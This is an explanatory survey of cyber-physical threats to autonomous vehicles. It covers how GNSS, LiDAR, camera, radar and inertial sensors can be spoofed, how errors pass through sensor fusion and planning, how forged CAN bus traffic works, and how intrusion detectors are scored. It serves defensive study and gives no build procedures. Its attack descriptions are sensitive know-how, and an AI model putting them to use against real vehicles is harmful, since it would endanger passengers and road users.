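# Cyber-physical threats to autonomous vehicles: how they are detected and how probabilistic models reason about them

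## How does an autonomous vehicle work, and what is a cyber-physical attack on one?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes, using sensors that measure the surroundings and the vehicle's own motion. Engineers grade automation on the SAE J3016 scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation) (Viktor and Kiss, 2026, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*). Driverless taxis are Level 4 because they need nobody at the wheel but operate only within a limited service area. Alphabet's Waymo, the best-known service, covered 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

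The driving computer relies entirely on measurements and messages, so someone who falsifies either can change where the vehicle goes without touching the steering wheel. Tracing one reading through the vehicle shows where that could happen.

### From sensor to wheel

Suppose a car has broken down 40 metres ahead of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, fires a pulse that bounces off the car's bumper and returns about 267 billionths of a second later. Multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives the distance, 40 metres. This measurement becomes one point in a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. According to Viktor and Kiss, a LiDAR with 64 laser lines can collect two to four million points a second.

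Perception software finds the cluster of points that belongs to the car, draws a box around it and labels it. Localization software works out where the vehicle itself is, often by matching sensor readings against a detailed map, so that the box is placed in the correct lane. Prediction software forecasts where everything nearby will be over the next few seconds (here, the broken-down car will stay where it is). Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this classical design, in which engineers build and tune each module separately.

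Each module treats the output of the one before it as correct, so a perception error can end in sudden braking or a collision. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) make this point about cars in particular in their *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", security researchers' name for a survey that sorts a field's results). But fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in another *SoK*, which covers 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. The error has to persist through every later stage. A phantom object beside the road, off any path the vehicle might take, may not affect how it drives.

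The stages are less separate in newer vehicles. In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns the whole process from sensor input to driving. Tesla switched to this design in 2024, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Many end-to-end systems still have recognizable intermediate steps, such as detecting objects or building a top-down map of the scene. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these systems are end-to-end because training tunes all of those steps towards the final plan. Waymo's system is somewhere between a staged and an end-to-end design. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a learned model that still outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the model generates.

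A security monitor can check an explicit list of objects against other evidence, but it has much less to check when a single network turns pixels into steering commands. Zhang and colleagues do not cover such end-to-end driving, so their conclusions carry over to the newest systems only with some caution.

An autonomous vehicle communicates over two networks. Its control units, the small computers that run the engine, brakes, steering and other systems, exchange short messages over a shared internal network called the CAN bus. V2X ("vehicle to everything") radio carries messages to and from other vehicles and roadside equipment, so the vehicle can learn of a hazard around a corner. Cryptography can show that a V2X message comes from a genuine sender but not that the message is true, because a compromised or faulty sender can broadcast something plausible and wrong (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin,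 2026, *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*).

### What the sensors measure

Most of the physics in the table below comes from Iqbal and colleagues, and the ultrasonic entry comes from *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*.

| Sensor | What it measures | Main limit, with no attacker present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Light falling on each pixel; software infers objects from it and, less reliably, distance | Glare, darkness, fog |
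| LiDAR | Distance to each point, from reflected laser light | Rain, fog and snow scatter the light |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from reflected radio waves | Coarse detail; echoes that arrive by indirect paths |
| Ultrasonic | Presence of nearby objects, from sound waves | Useful mainly at low speed |
| GNSS receiver (satellite positioning, including GPS) | Distances to several satellites, which give a position to within 2–5 metres under open sky | Tunnels; signals that bounce off buildings |
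| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rate of turn, 100 to 1,000 times a second | Small errors accumulate, so the position estimate drifts |

No sensor in the table works well in all conditions, but their weaknesses differ. Fog that ruins a camera image may leave radar unaffected, and a tunnel blocks GNSS without affecting LiDAR. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate, so one sensor can compensate for another's weakness. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars on its sixth-generation vehicles, with overlapping fields of view, and Waymo (2026) describes LiDAR and radar as the backup where a camera's view is poor. By contrast, Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which began in Austin in June 2025, relies on cameras alone, so a false image can't be checked against another type of sensor.

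Fusion software can merge the sensors' raw data, or it can match objects that each sensor's own software has already detected. In the second approach, the fusion software projects each LiDAR bounding box onto the camera image and, if it overlaps a camera box enough, treats the two as the same object. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target this matching logic, so extra sensors add protection but also give attackers another target.

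For position and motion, the workhorse is the Kalman filter, which R. E. Kalman published in 1960. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, set it out as a repeating cycle of prediction and correction, with a comparison in the middle. Say the filter's estimate puts a car at the 100-metre mark of a straight road, moving at 20 metres a second. One second later, the prediction is 120 metres. The GNSS receiver gives 123. The gap of 3 metres between measured and predicted value is the residual, and the filter moves its estimate part of the way across it:

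new estimate = prediction + K × residual

The gain K depends on how uncertain the prediction and the receiver's reading are. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the reading a variance of 3, K is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the new estimate is 120.75 metres. A more precise receiver would raise K, and a more certain prediction would lower it.

This makes the residual useful for detecting problems. On an ordinary drive it stays near zero. If the receiver suddenly gives 160 metres, the residual is 40. The basic filter has no rule for rejecting such a reading, so it would apply the same K and shift its estimate by 10 metres. Designers therefore have to add a separate check.

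### Attacks that cross over

The vocabulary for these attacks comes from George Loukas, a security researcher at the University of Greenwich, who published the textbook *Cyber-Physical Attacks* in 2015. According to Austin's 2015 review, the book defines a cyber-physical attack as a breach in cyberspace that adversely affects physical space. A physical-cyber attack is the reverse, a breach in physical space that adversely affects cyberspace. Loukas counts physical manipulation of a sensor's input as a physical-cyber attack. "Cyber-physical threat" covers both directions. An attack's domain is the side on which it starts, either cyber (networks and software) or physical (the surroundings that a sensor measures).

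In *Detecting cyber-physical threats in an autonomous robotic vehicle using Bayesian Networks*, Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues staged cyber and physical attacks on a small robot they had built. In one cyber attack, a rogue device on the robot's CAN bus replayed packets, so the bus carried traffic that the robot's own units had never sent. On a car, a false CAN message might carry a wheel speed that no wheel sensor measured, and a control unit that used it would brake or steer based on false data.

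In the physical attack, the researchers disturbed the robot's compass with a magnetic field, without altering any software or sending any message. The compass worked as designed but gave an incorrect reading. The wrong bearing causes harm only when the vehicle steers by it, so the attack runs from physical to cyber and back to physical. Loukas's book has a section on such chains.

The domain labels can be misleading about what the attacker did. Bezemskij and colleagues class a rogue device attack as cyber, presumably because the breach takes place in the messages, even though somebody had to physically install the device.

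Results from a robot like this one don't apply directly to a car. Zhang and colleagues find the same basic chain of modules in cars, ground robots and drones, but the smaller machines typically rely on GNSS, wheel counters and inertial units, while cars need lane-level precision and therefore fuse many sensors with detailed maps. A magnet that confuses a small robot would probably be less effective against a robotaxi, which has much more evidence to contradict the false reading.

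### Attack, fault or bad weather

An anomaly is an observation outside what is normal for the vehicle, whatever its cause. For example, if a compass bearing jumps by 30 degrees, someone may have brought a magnet near the compass, the sensor may be failing, or the vehicle may be passing a large steel structure.

Sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, may produce much the same errors as weather, buildings or mechanical faults. A raindrop very near a LiDAR's laser can return a peak of light similar to that of an object on the road, according to *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*. Buildings reflect satellite signals, which adds metres, sometimes tens of metres, to the distances that a GNSS receiver measures, and Iqbal and colleagues note that these readings still pass the usual signal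 checks. They also calculate that if a camera and a LiDAR slip out of alignment by one degree, their views of an object 100 metres away differ by 1.75 metres, which is enough for the software to attach the wrong LiDAR points to a pedestrian.

Standards bodies and regulators address each cause of a hazard separately. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as those caused by bad weather. UN Regulation 155 covers attacks, and manufacturers meet it through the process in ISO/SAE 21434. This division works at the design stage, but on the road the software receives only an abnormal reading with no label for its cause.

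Context helps narrow down the possible causes of an abnormal sensor reading. Heavy rain degrades every LiDAR and camera on the vehicle at once, so a disturbance in a single LiDAR on a dry day must have another cause. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to rank the remaining causes, by combining how common each one is with how likely it is to produce the reading.

### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

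Detection means establishing that something is wrong. Diagnosis means working out what caused it and which part of the vehicle it affects. Recovery means driving on safely, or stopping safely if that is impossible. Bezemskij and colleagues built a new detector partly because vehicle detectors at the time could raise an alarm but could not determine whether an attack had a cyber or a physical origin.

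Diagnosis matters because the right response to a disagreement between sensors depends on which one is wrong. Suppose the GNSS position and the position calculated from the inertial unit drift 20 metres apart, which is easy to detect. If the GNSS reading is false, the vehicle should ignore it and rely on inertial and wheel measurements for a while. If the inertial unit is faulty, the same response would make the vehicle ignore the correct GNSS position and rely on the faulty unit.

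Even the correct response works only for a limited time, because an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 18 metres after one minute (half of 0.01 × 60²).

Iqbal and colleagues describe the whole process as a loop. The vehicle monitors whether its sensors are healthy and agree with one another, detects a problem, and mitigates it by slowing down, leaving more room or switching to a reduced set of sensors. It then returns to normal driving, or makes a minimum-risk stop if the problem persists. Some problems have much simpler remedies. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles, for example, have systems that clean dirty cameras.

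### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. That choice affects both the true positive rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate, which is the share of normal cases that do.

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores nine short stretches of driving. The four under attack get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five normal ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

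| Alarm threshold | Attacks caught | True positive rate | False alarms | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs here, and the attack has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

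Researchers like the AUC because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. A vehicle has to run at one threshold, and it checks its sensors constantly. Bezemskij and colleagues collected their robot's data once a second. If a detector checks data that often, a false positive rate of 1%, which looks excellent on a ROC curve, means 36 false alarms an hour during normal driving.

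## What can attacks on a vehicle's sensors do?

Researchers have produced false readings in every type of sensor on an autonomous vehicle. Far fewer have shown that a false reading makes a vehicle crash, brake or leave its lane. Many tests used recorded data or a single sensor, and most tests with a moving vehicle ran at low speed, so the test conditions matter about as much as the result.

### False position

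A spoofed GNSS receiver gives a normal-looking position that is wrong. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sorts these attacks by their effect. A parked car can seem to be moving, and a moving car can seem to have stopped, which could lead to an abrupt stop or a dangerous manoeuvre at a fork in the road. The reported position can also drift from the true one in many small steps, which is much harder to detect than a sudden jump because each step leaves only a small residual. Jamming is cruder and leaves the receiver with no position, as a tunnel does.

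The effect of false GNSS data depends on how heavily the vehicle's software relies on GNSS, and a car relies on it less than a small robot does. Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe how Shen and colleagues (2020) used false GNSS data to take a simulated car off the road when its localization software fused several sensors. The attack worked only when the GNSS reading could outweigh those from more reliable sensors, and the error had to keep growing for some time.

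Zhang and colleagues add that attackers can usually control a GNSS error only to within metres, because of noise and because they don't know exactly what equipment the vehicle has. An error of that size matters in a lane 3 or 4 metres wide, but it gives the attacker little control over where the car ends up.

### False, missing and displaced objects in LiDAR

An attack on a LiDAR can add objects that don't exist, remove objects that do, or shift the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that earlier physical tests were limited to speeds of 5 km/h and distances of 15 metres. They tried to hide a pedestrian from a real car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a closed road, starting the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. For safety, the pedestrian stood 2 metres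 outside the lane.

The table gives the share of cases in which detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h. One of the two LiDARs has a pulse check, which tests whether a returning pulse is the LiDAR's own. Manufacturers added the check to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another.

| Distance to pedestrian | No pulse check, normal driving | No pulse check, under attack | Pulse check, normal driving | Pulse check, under attack |
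| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. So on the LiDAR without a pulse check, the attack hid the pedestrian for almost the whole stretch in which a car could still have stopped. The result for the LiDAR with the check is harder to interpret, because at 20 to 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack. The two LiDARs also ran with different detection software, so the pulse check may not explain all of the difference between them.

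No driving software controlled that car, so Sato and colleagues ran a full test on a development vehicle with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it hit the mock car at up to 5 km/h. In another run, a false wall made the vehicle brake from 15 km/h to a stop and stay stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

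These runs show that a LiDAR error can determine what a vehicle does, at least when the software uses LiDAR data to find obstacles. The false wall also depended on an older type of LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. Newer models randomize their timing, which blocks that attack. The attack that hides objects leaves a distinctive random scatter of points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect fairly easily.

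*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) hid objects from the LiDAR of a car moving at under 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 167 of 200 cases in one scenario, but only within 4 metres of the sensor. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked localization instead of object detection. In tests on ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular LiDAR-based localization methods tested.

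### Misread signs and wrong depth in cameras

Most attacks on cameras alter the scene rather than the camera itself. For example, a pattern on a traffic sign can make recognition software miss the sign or report one that isn't there. Academic papers report high success rates for these attacks, but mostly in tests on academic software.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the published sign-hiding attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car every time, and the other 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar academic software.

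One reason may be that three of the four cars store a sign in memory once they recognize it. A one-second view was enough for the car to retain the sign for at least a minute, until it had driven past the sign's position. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work whenever the car might recognize it, while a false sign has to register only once.

Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to recognize a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each chance would keep it hidden for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. Under the same assumption, a false sign with a 10% chance of registering each time would register at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches.

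Memory alone can't explain these results, though. The car that the two attacks fooled does store stop signs, and the only car that doesn't store them resisted all six attacks on it. Wang and colleagues also tested at about 8 km/h, in bright sun, on an empty parking roof, and they looked at driver-assistance displays, not at a car driving itself. A robotaxi with a detailed map may already have the stop sign on that map.

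Patterns can also hide a vehicle or a person from a camera-based detector. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect is hard to sustain because the pattern is fixed, while the camera's view of it changes with distance, angle and light.

Depth estimation is a separate weakness. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and its software estimates depth from how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearer points shift more. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reports that repeated patterns can upset this calculation. The pickets of a fence look alike, for example, so the software may match a picket in one image with its neighbour in the other. If a fence 10 metres away should produce a shift of 20 pixels, a mismatch that increases the shift to 25 pixels makes the fence appear to be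 8 metres away.

The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi, found the problem across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, a checkerboard-like pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi stresses that this can happen without an attacker, so it is a safety problem as well as a security one.

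However, repetition alone does not fool every system. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was placed almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. The Florida team found that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. A vehicle's exposure probably depends on both its depth software and the scene.

An attack can also cause the opposite error, making a real obstacle fade out of the depth map. In simulations for *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a human figure with a specially designed texture blended into the background.

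A stereo camera can misjudge distance even when only one of its lenses is disturbed. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) compares two recordings of the same scene from a commercial stereo camera, one made normally and one with a lens disturbed. With the lens disturbed, the software reported a dense surface much closer than the real one, although the other lens had a clear view.

### False range and speed in radar

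Automotive radar measures both distance and closing speed, and in a crude fake the two tend to disagree. For example, an object's distance might drop by 10 metres in a second while its closing speed reads zero. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov, 2021) showed with proof-of-concept hardware that an attacker can make the two agree. In one demonstration the radar reported a vehicle making an emergency stop, and in the other a vehicle accelerating, both with physically plausible motion. A car that acted on those readings might brake or speed up when it shouldn't.

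Radar attacks can also remove or displace real objects. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, an attack system that added, removed and moved objects without prior knowledge of the victim radar's settings. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), false and displaced obstacles led to hazardous driving decisions on an autonomous vehicle testbed.

In practice, radar attacks are limited mostly by signal strength and aim. According to Zhang and colleagues, the false signal weakens with distance, hiding a real object requires overpowering its echo, and faking a direction requires precise control. They also classify most of these attacks as working on vehicles that rely on radar alone. Khan and colleagues consider radar attacks underexplored, even though radar is the sensor vehicles depend on most in bad weather.

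### False motion and distance

Some sounds make the tiny moving parts in inertial sensors vibrate, so the sensors report acceleration or rotation that never happened. A car can usually correct the resulting drift using GNSS, wheel sensors and LiDAR. A drone has less time to correct it because it uses inertial readings hundreds of times a second to stay level.

*Light Commands* (2020), a paper mainly about voice assistants, describes earlier work on attacks that use sound. Son and colleagues disabled the inertial sensors of drones with ultrasound, and Nashimoto and colleagues showed that sound can affect software that combines data from several motion sensors. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) tested a wide range of consumer devices. Zhang and colleagues doubt that acoustic attacks carry over well to road vehicles, because the sound source has to be close and well aligned, and background noise,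 mounting and shielding all interfere.

Ultrasonic sensors are exposed to sound more directly. *Light Commands* cites Yan and colleagues, who blocked the sensors' readings and produced false ones. The likely harm is a needless stop, or a low-speed collision when the sensor misses an obstacle.

### How an error reaches the brakes

All of these attacks start with a wrong sensor reading, and most of the papers stop at or soon after that point. Zhang and colleagues follow the error further with a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is an attack, an error in some part of the vehicle's software, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to spread along it.

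Their worked example is a false lead vehicle, in which LiDAR points imitate a car just ahead and the real car brakes hard. For that to happen:

1. The false points have to look enough like a vehicle for the LiDAR detector to report one.
2. The report has to survive fusion. The camera shows an empty road, so the LiDAR's evidence has to outweigh the camera's.
3. The false vehicle has to persist over several frames (a frame is one complete scan or image), so that the software doesn't discard it as noise.
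4. The planner has to treat it as an obstacle in the car's path, close enough to need immediate braking.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this direct route is often impractical, mainly because of the last condition. Nearby objects return dense clusters of points, and it is still difficult to fake a convincing cluster within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. But what counts as close depends on the car's speed. Sato and colleagues placed around 1,000 false points some 20 to 30 metres ahead of a car moving at 60 km/h, which is about where it would have to start braking. Their test used an older LiDAR and had no driving software in control, so it supports part of the chain but did not test the fusion step.

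Zhang and colleagues grade each error on several attributes, relying most on precision and continuity. Precision is how accurately the attacker can produce the intended error, and continuity is how reliably that error recurs from frame to frame. If an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, they rate its continuity no higher than medium.

Attacks differ in how much continuity and precision they need. Gradually moving a car's estimated position out of its lane takes continuity above all, because the filter would otherwise correct the error. Making a tracked vehicle seem to drift into the next lane also takes precision, since the false positions have to form a believable path. Tracking software bridges brief gaps in detection, so hiding an object for one frame achieves little, but a false object can persist through frames in which the attack fails.

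Planning filters out more errors, though how it does so depends on the system. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform, smooths other vehicles' paths before predicting their movements and may make no prediction for something that is barely moving. In one published attack, a small error in a parked car's perceived position grows into a false prediction that the car is pulling out, but Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo would make no prediction for that car. Whether an error is dangerous also depends on the situation on the road. For example, a missed stop sign is dangerous only when other traffic or a pedestrian is crossing.

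The graphs are qualitative. Two experts separately drew each one by hand from published papers, then settled their differences. When 15 outside specialists reviewed a selection, at least 90% rated the attack paths correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. The graphs are therefore good for finding the step at which an attack is likely to fail, but poorly suited to estimating how often it would succeed.

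### Does fusion protect the vehicle?

Zhang and colleagues regard fusion as a major obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. If an attacker removes an object from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that they examined, researchers had tested only four against fused sensors. The success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well they would work on a vehicle that combines its sensors.

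Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only seven looked at systems that fuse data from several sensors. They warn that the fusion software is itself a target, and argue that researchers too often recommend fusion without checking that it would stop the attack in question. They add that redundancy can even help the attacker, because a system trusts a false reading more when several sensors agree on it.

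Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. But a deliberate attack can make both sensors fail at once, and then multiplying their error rates no longer gives the probability that both miss the obstacle.

The effect of an attack also depends on the fusion rule, which combines the sensors' reports. If a vehicle brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by faking an obstacle on one sensor, but must fool both to hide a real one. If it brakes only when both agree, the attacker must fool both to fake an obstacle but only one to hide a real one. Real systems weigh the evidence more subtly, but they still face some of this trade-off.

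Published attacks have defeated sensor fusion in some tests. Zhang and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues, who made an object that misled the camera and LiDAR at the same time, and Hallyburton and colleagues, who falsified only the LiDAR data and still got a false result through fusion. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in a *SoK* on weaknesses in sensor hardware, find that neither fusion nor feedback control fully defends a system. Sato and colleagues, who have the strongest LiDAR results, call fusion useful but far from sufficient.

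Khan and colleagues fed false data straight into the software to demonstrate that sensor fusion can fail. This is evidence that the software would accept such data, but not that anyone could produce it on a road. Only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed included any real-world testing.

Fusion seems to defeat many attacks that ignore it, but it is much weaker against attackers who plan for it. It also helps only where the sensors work in different ways. The two lenses of a stereo camera measure depth by the same method, and a vehicle that drives on cameras alone, like those in Tesla's robotaxi pilot, meets the "camera-only" condition that several of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' graph require. How much protection fusion gives a commercial robotaxi is unknown. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to cost and partly to the fact that companies rarely open their fusion software to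 academic researchers.

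## How do attacks come through a vehicle's internal network, and how is false traffic detected?

An attacker who reaches the CAN bus can write false sensor readings or brake commands directly onto it, without fooling a sensor. Accurate sensors offer little protection against false brake commands.

### Why any unit can send any message

Bosch designed CAN in the 1980s to replace separate wires, when cars had no connection to the outside world. All the units share one pair of wires, and every message reaches all of them. A message consists mainly of an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. The identifier gives the message's subject, such as wheel speed, and its priority. If two units start transmitting at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first.

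A CAN message doesn't identify its sender. Manufacturers normally assign each identifier to one unit, but the protocol doesn't enforce this, so a door controller could send a message with the brake unit's identifier and the receivers would accept it. Each message has a checksum that catches bits flipped by electrical noise, but it can't catch a forgery, because the forger's hardware computes a correct checksum for the false data. CAN also has no encryption and no authorization (rules about which unit may do what), according to *can-train-and-test* (2023).

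| Attack | What happens on the bus | Effect on the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flooding | High-priority messages take up nearly all the time | Other units' messages arrive late or not at all |
| Replay | Genuine messages from earlier appear again | Units act on old readings or commands |
| False readings or commands | Invented messages mix with genuine ones | Units may follow the false ones |
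| Silencing | One unit's messages stop | Other units lose a reading they need |
| Masquerade | One unit's messages stop and false ones replace them | Units follow the false ones, and nothing genuine contradicts them |

An attacker can send false traffic from a planted device, as Bezemskij and colleagues did in their replay attack on a robot, or from one of the vehicle's own units after taking it over. A planted device is easier to detect in one respect, because it is an extra sender with its own electrical characteristics.

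### From the laboratory to a recall

Karl Koscher, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published the first broad demonstration of attacks through a car's internal network in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). From inside a production car's network, they could disable the brakes, brake individual wheels and stop the engine, regardless of what the driver did. The attack required prior physical access to the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, who were much the same team, accepted the criticism that this was unrealistic and showed that an attacker could also get in remotely.

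In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a 2014 Jeep on a highway, as eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* (2015) reported. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile network operator blocked long-range access, and owners received a software update.

Fiat Chrysler's American arm, FCA US, learned of the weakness from an outside security test in January 2014, according to the chronology it gave the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (FCA US, 2015). It added improvements to new vehicles from July 2014 but did not update vehicles already on the road until July 2015. FCA US knew of no misuse outside research and held that the weakness was not a safety defect in law, but it agreed to a recall after NHTSA asked for one. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked (*ODI Resume*, 2015).

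### Timing and rate

Most CAN messages go out on a fixed schedule. If a unit reports wheel speed every 10 milliseconds, a detector that counts messages with the wheel-speed identifier should find 10 in every 100 milliseconds. If an attacker adds a false message midway between each pair of genuine ones, the count rises to 20 and the gap between messages falls to 5 milliseconds.

The threshold has to allow for ordinary delays. If a more urgent message holds up one report by 2 milliseconds, that report arrives 12 milliseconds after the one before it, and the next comes only 8 milliseconds later. A detector that raises an alarm at gaps under 7 milliseconds ignores that 8-millisecond gap and still catches the attack at the first false message. A 9-millisecond threshold would cause false alarms whenever the bus was busy.

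The survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) lists a timing detector by Moore and colleagues that raises an alarm after three odd gaps between messages in a row. In tests on a real car, it caught 99.98% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.294%. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed, 2026) used recordings from a car in which a message sent 100 times a second made up about 4.5% of the traffic, which implies that the whole bus carried roughly 2,200 messages a second. If Moore's false positive rate applies to single messages, the detector would raise six or seven false alarms every second on such a bus.

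Timing checks don't work for messages triggered by events, such as a button press, because these messages have no fixed schedule. They also miss masquerade attacks, in which false messages replace the genuine ones, so the detector still counts 10 messages in every 100 milliseconds.

### Message content

A detector can also compare each message's data with the data before it, since a car's speed can't jump from 50 to 200 km/h in a hundredth of a second. Stabili and colleagues' method, described in the 2025 survey, counts the bits that differ between consecutive messages with the same identifier. In binary, 50 (00110010) differs from 51 (00110011) in one bit and from 200 (11001000) in six. The detector learns the usual range of counts for each identifier and raises an alarm when a count falls outside it.

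This method needs little enough computation to run on a car's own hardware, but it is crude. Going from 63 to 64 flips seven bits, more than the impossible jump to 200. The method is therefore probably better at catching random data than at catching a false but plausible speed.

A more informative check compares different signals. If the reported speed climbs while the accelerator is untouched, either something is wrong or the car is rolling downhill. Casillo and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to make this kind of comparison in a driving simulator. It is difficult to know which bytes mean what, because manufacturers keep the formats secret and the formats differ between makers and even between models (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks*).

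Combining the two kinds of check helps. Koyama and colleagues checked both the gap between messages and the change in their data, and caught about 97.6% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.003%. Even that rate, if counted per message, would produce a false alarm every 15 seconds on the bus described above.

### Fingerprinting the sender

CAN messages don't include the sender's identity, but a detector can infer it from their timing. Every control unit has its own clock, which runs slightly fast or slow. If a unit is meant to send a message every 10 milliseconds and its clock is 50 millionths fast, each message goes out a little early, and after a minute the unit is 3 milliseconds ahead of schedule. If a different unit starts to send those messages, the drift changes. In the 2025 survey's table, Cho and Shin's clock method caught every attack, with a false positive rate of 0.055%.

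Voltage can also identify the sender, since no two units drive the wires to exactly the same level. *Identifying ECUs Using Inimitable Characteristics of Signals in Controller Area Networks* (2016) was an early proposal to use these differences for protection without changing CAN itself ("ECU" means a control unit). A later system called Scission identified the sender correctly 99.85% of the time, with no false positives. Other researchers locate the sender from the tiny difference in when its signal reaches the two ends of the bus.

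The main obstacle to fingerprinting is the measuring equipment. Early voltage methods needed an oscilloscope taking up to 2.5 billion samples a second, though later ones need far fewer. Fingerprints also change as parts warm up and age, so the detector has to keep relearning them. Fingerprinting can't expose a hijacked unit that sends false data under its own identifier, because the fingerprint is correct.

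### Learned models of normal traffic

Masquerades are hard to catch with fixed rules, so many recent detectors learn what normal traffic looks like. One such detector, built by Ameen and colleagues, turns 50 to 400 consecutive messages into a graph. Each identifier is a node, with an arrow to every identifier whose message comes right after one of its own. Each node also carries the average and spread of the values in its messages. A neural network then labels the whole graph as normal or under attack.

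Ameen and colleagues tested it on ROAD, a public dataset of more than three and a half hours of traffic from a real car. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the attacks with the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still.

| What the false messages reported | Messages per second | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four false wheel speeds | 100 | 0.999 |
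| Speedometer at its maximum | 100 | 0.988 |
| Reversing lights off | 100 | 0.913 |
| Reversing lights on | 100 | 0.888 |
| Engine coolant at its maximum temperature | 10 | 0.831 |

The reversing light signal is a single bit, so falsifying it barely changes the averages. The coolant message is rare, and 78% of the shortest stretches of traffic during that attack contained none, so the detector had nothing to find in them.

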